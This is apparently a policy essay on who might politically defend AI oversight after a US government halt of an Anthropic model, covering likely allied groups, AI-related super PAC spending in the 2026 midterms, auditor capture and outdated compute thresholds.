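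*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the two cases together amount to licensing without a law. The cases also bear on how difficult a halt would be. Despite heavy private investment, the government withdrew a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. It did so within hours and without a vote in Congress, and the company complied.

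But this halt was close to the easiest kind to impose. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor. No data center construction stopped, and 19 days was too short for suppliers to lose contracts or for lenders to worry about their loans. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic already. A cap on the whole industry would leave customers with no newer model to switch to, and it would give chipmakers, banks and construction unions a reason to join the opposition at once.

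The halt also had few visible defenders outside the government. The Brennan Center (2026), which favors oversight of AI, called the ban "chaotic". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the voluntary program would become compulsory in practice. Just Security points out that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no legal basis. A halt that depends on officials' discretion can end as soon as they reach a deal with the company.

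The uncertainty gave companies a reason to want legislation. Some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico. Even as it protested the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Companies that want such a law for predictability would probably also want it to limit officials' power over them.

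The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Secret rules are unlikely to gain defenders, because an auditor can't train staff to apply them, an insurer can't offer a discount for following them, and voters won't know if a later president drops them.

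### Who might defend oversight

Several groups could form a counter-constituency, but each has a reason to stay out of some fights.

| Group | Why it might defend oversight | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors and evaluators | Required testing brings them work | A halt would leave fewer new models to test |
| Insurers | Test results help them set prices | They can refuse to cover AI |
| Companies that already comply | Repeal would help rivals that have not paid the cost | They may want the rules without the inspectors |
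| Unions | Members want a say over AI at work | Construction unions want more data centers |
| Parents' groups | They want limits on children's use of chatbots | Those limits do little about the most advanced models |
| State officials | A federal override would reduce their authority | They also compete for AI investment |
| Voters | Most want more regulation | Few choose a candidate mainly because of AI |

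Auditors would be the group most likely to lobby for a testing requirement, because their income would depend on it. But that would also give them a reason to prefer continued development with testing to a pause, so they might oppose a slowdown even if its advocates had expected their support.

Insurers are harder to predict. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to reduce it. A law that made developers liable for harm, or required them to carry insurance, would give insurers a reason to reduce the risk. In the 19th century, for example, American companies that insured steam boilers also inspected them. But they could learn from frequent explosions, whereas an AI catastrophe might have no precedent and be too large for any insurer to cover.

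Politicians of both parties are reluctant to oppose parents' groups, so these groups could be valuable allies against a federal override of all state AI laws. But the industry could split the alliance by supporting an exemption for child-safety laws, like the one in Trump's order.

### Campaign money in 2026

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the midterms by November 6, based on the news site Transformer's tally of federal records. Groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million of that, or 61 percent, and industry groups spent $27.9 million.

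These figures leave out lobbying and much of the issue advertising. Leading the Future (the main industry network) and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), five times what the industry groups had reported spending by November.

| Network | Main backers | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Founders of Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
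| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and researchers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' and professors' unions, Democratic donors | All the candidates they opposed lost |

Much of the pro-safety money came from one AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, though The Next Web reported in July that the money was restricted to policy education. The researcher Molly White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) that the contest mirrored the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's interests changed, the largest network on the pro-safety side could lose most of its funding. Money from the unions is more independent of the industry, but they want workers and the public to have more control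 over AI, not necessarily to slow it.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, but its own record may reflect the national swing to the Democrats. It backed candidates in both parties, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost, as we would expect in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The third group's perfect record is open to the same doubt, since nine of the ten people it opposed were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a House Democrat from Los Angeles. The national swing can't explain his defeat, though voters may have had other reasons to replace him.

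Two state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI laws ran for Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, won a House seat. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future campaigned against him. Fortune (2026) reports that his opponent was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg.

The evidence about voters is also hard to interpret. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can name many major factors when a pollster lists them, and the question combined AI with local construction. Nearly all the local ballot measures on data centers went against the industry, but voters can oppose a local data center without opposing frontier AI.

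The money may matter more through what legislators believe about it. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) expects legislators to fear the industry's super PACs less after these losses. He predicts that Congress will pass a strong law on frontier AI early in 2027, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. If Democrats have 56 Senate seats, as Hashim thought they might, the bill would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and has said that it is preparing for 2028.

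### Could the defenders distort the rules?

Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. This problem could be worse in AI than in accounting because there are only a few frontier developers. An evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left after a bad report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a field experiment there, Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

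A similar fund could pay AI evaluators. It would work less well if only two or three organizations had the skill to test a frontier model, since a company would soon face the same evaluator again and might later hire the evaluator's staff. Government scientists could do some of the rechecking.

Critics of AI regulation also argue that large companies support it because it burdens their rivals. Fixed costs can indeed weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If testing costs $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.02 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. California's law avoids much of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But that also removes one reason for large companies to defend the law, so legislators have to choose between treating small companies fairly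 and gaining the support of large ones.

A rule can be good even if an incumbent supports it. DuPont expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol, which still protected the ozone layer. A better test of a rule is whether it would be worth its cost if no company gained from it. A requirement to secure model weights could pass that test, but a requirement to hire a licensed compliance officer for every small model probably would not.

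The hardest problem is that AI changes quickly, so a rule with loyal defenders may become the wrong rule. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose better methods let developers reach the same ability with a third of the computing each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need:

10²⁶ / (3 × 3) = about 1.1 × 10²⁵

It would be just as dangerous, but the law would no longer cover it. Companies and auditors that had built their procedures around the old threshold might still resist a change, as the permit owners did.

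One answer is to protect the procedure for setting rules but leave the rules easy to revise. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, without ratifying a new treaty, and they have done so several times. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, though they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

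Officials can also use an easy revision procedure to loosen a rule. This was less of a risk with CFCs, because companies selling the substitutes gained from faster deadlines. In AI, the companies that know most about the tests will often want them to be lighter. A body that revises the rules would therefore need its own technical staff and a budget that the industry's allies could not easily cut.
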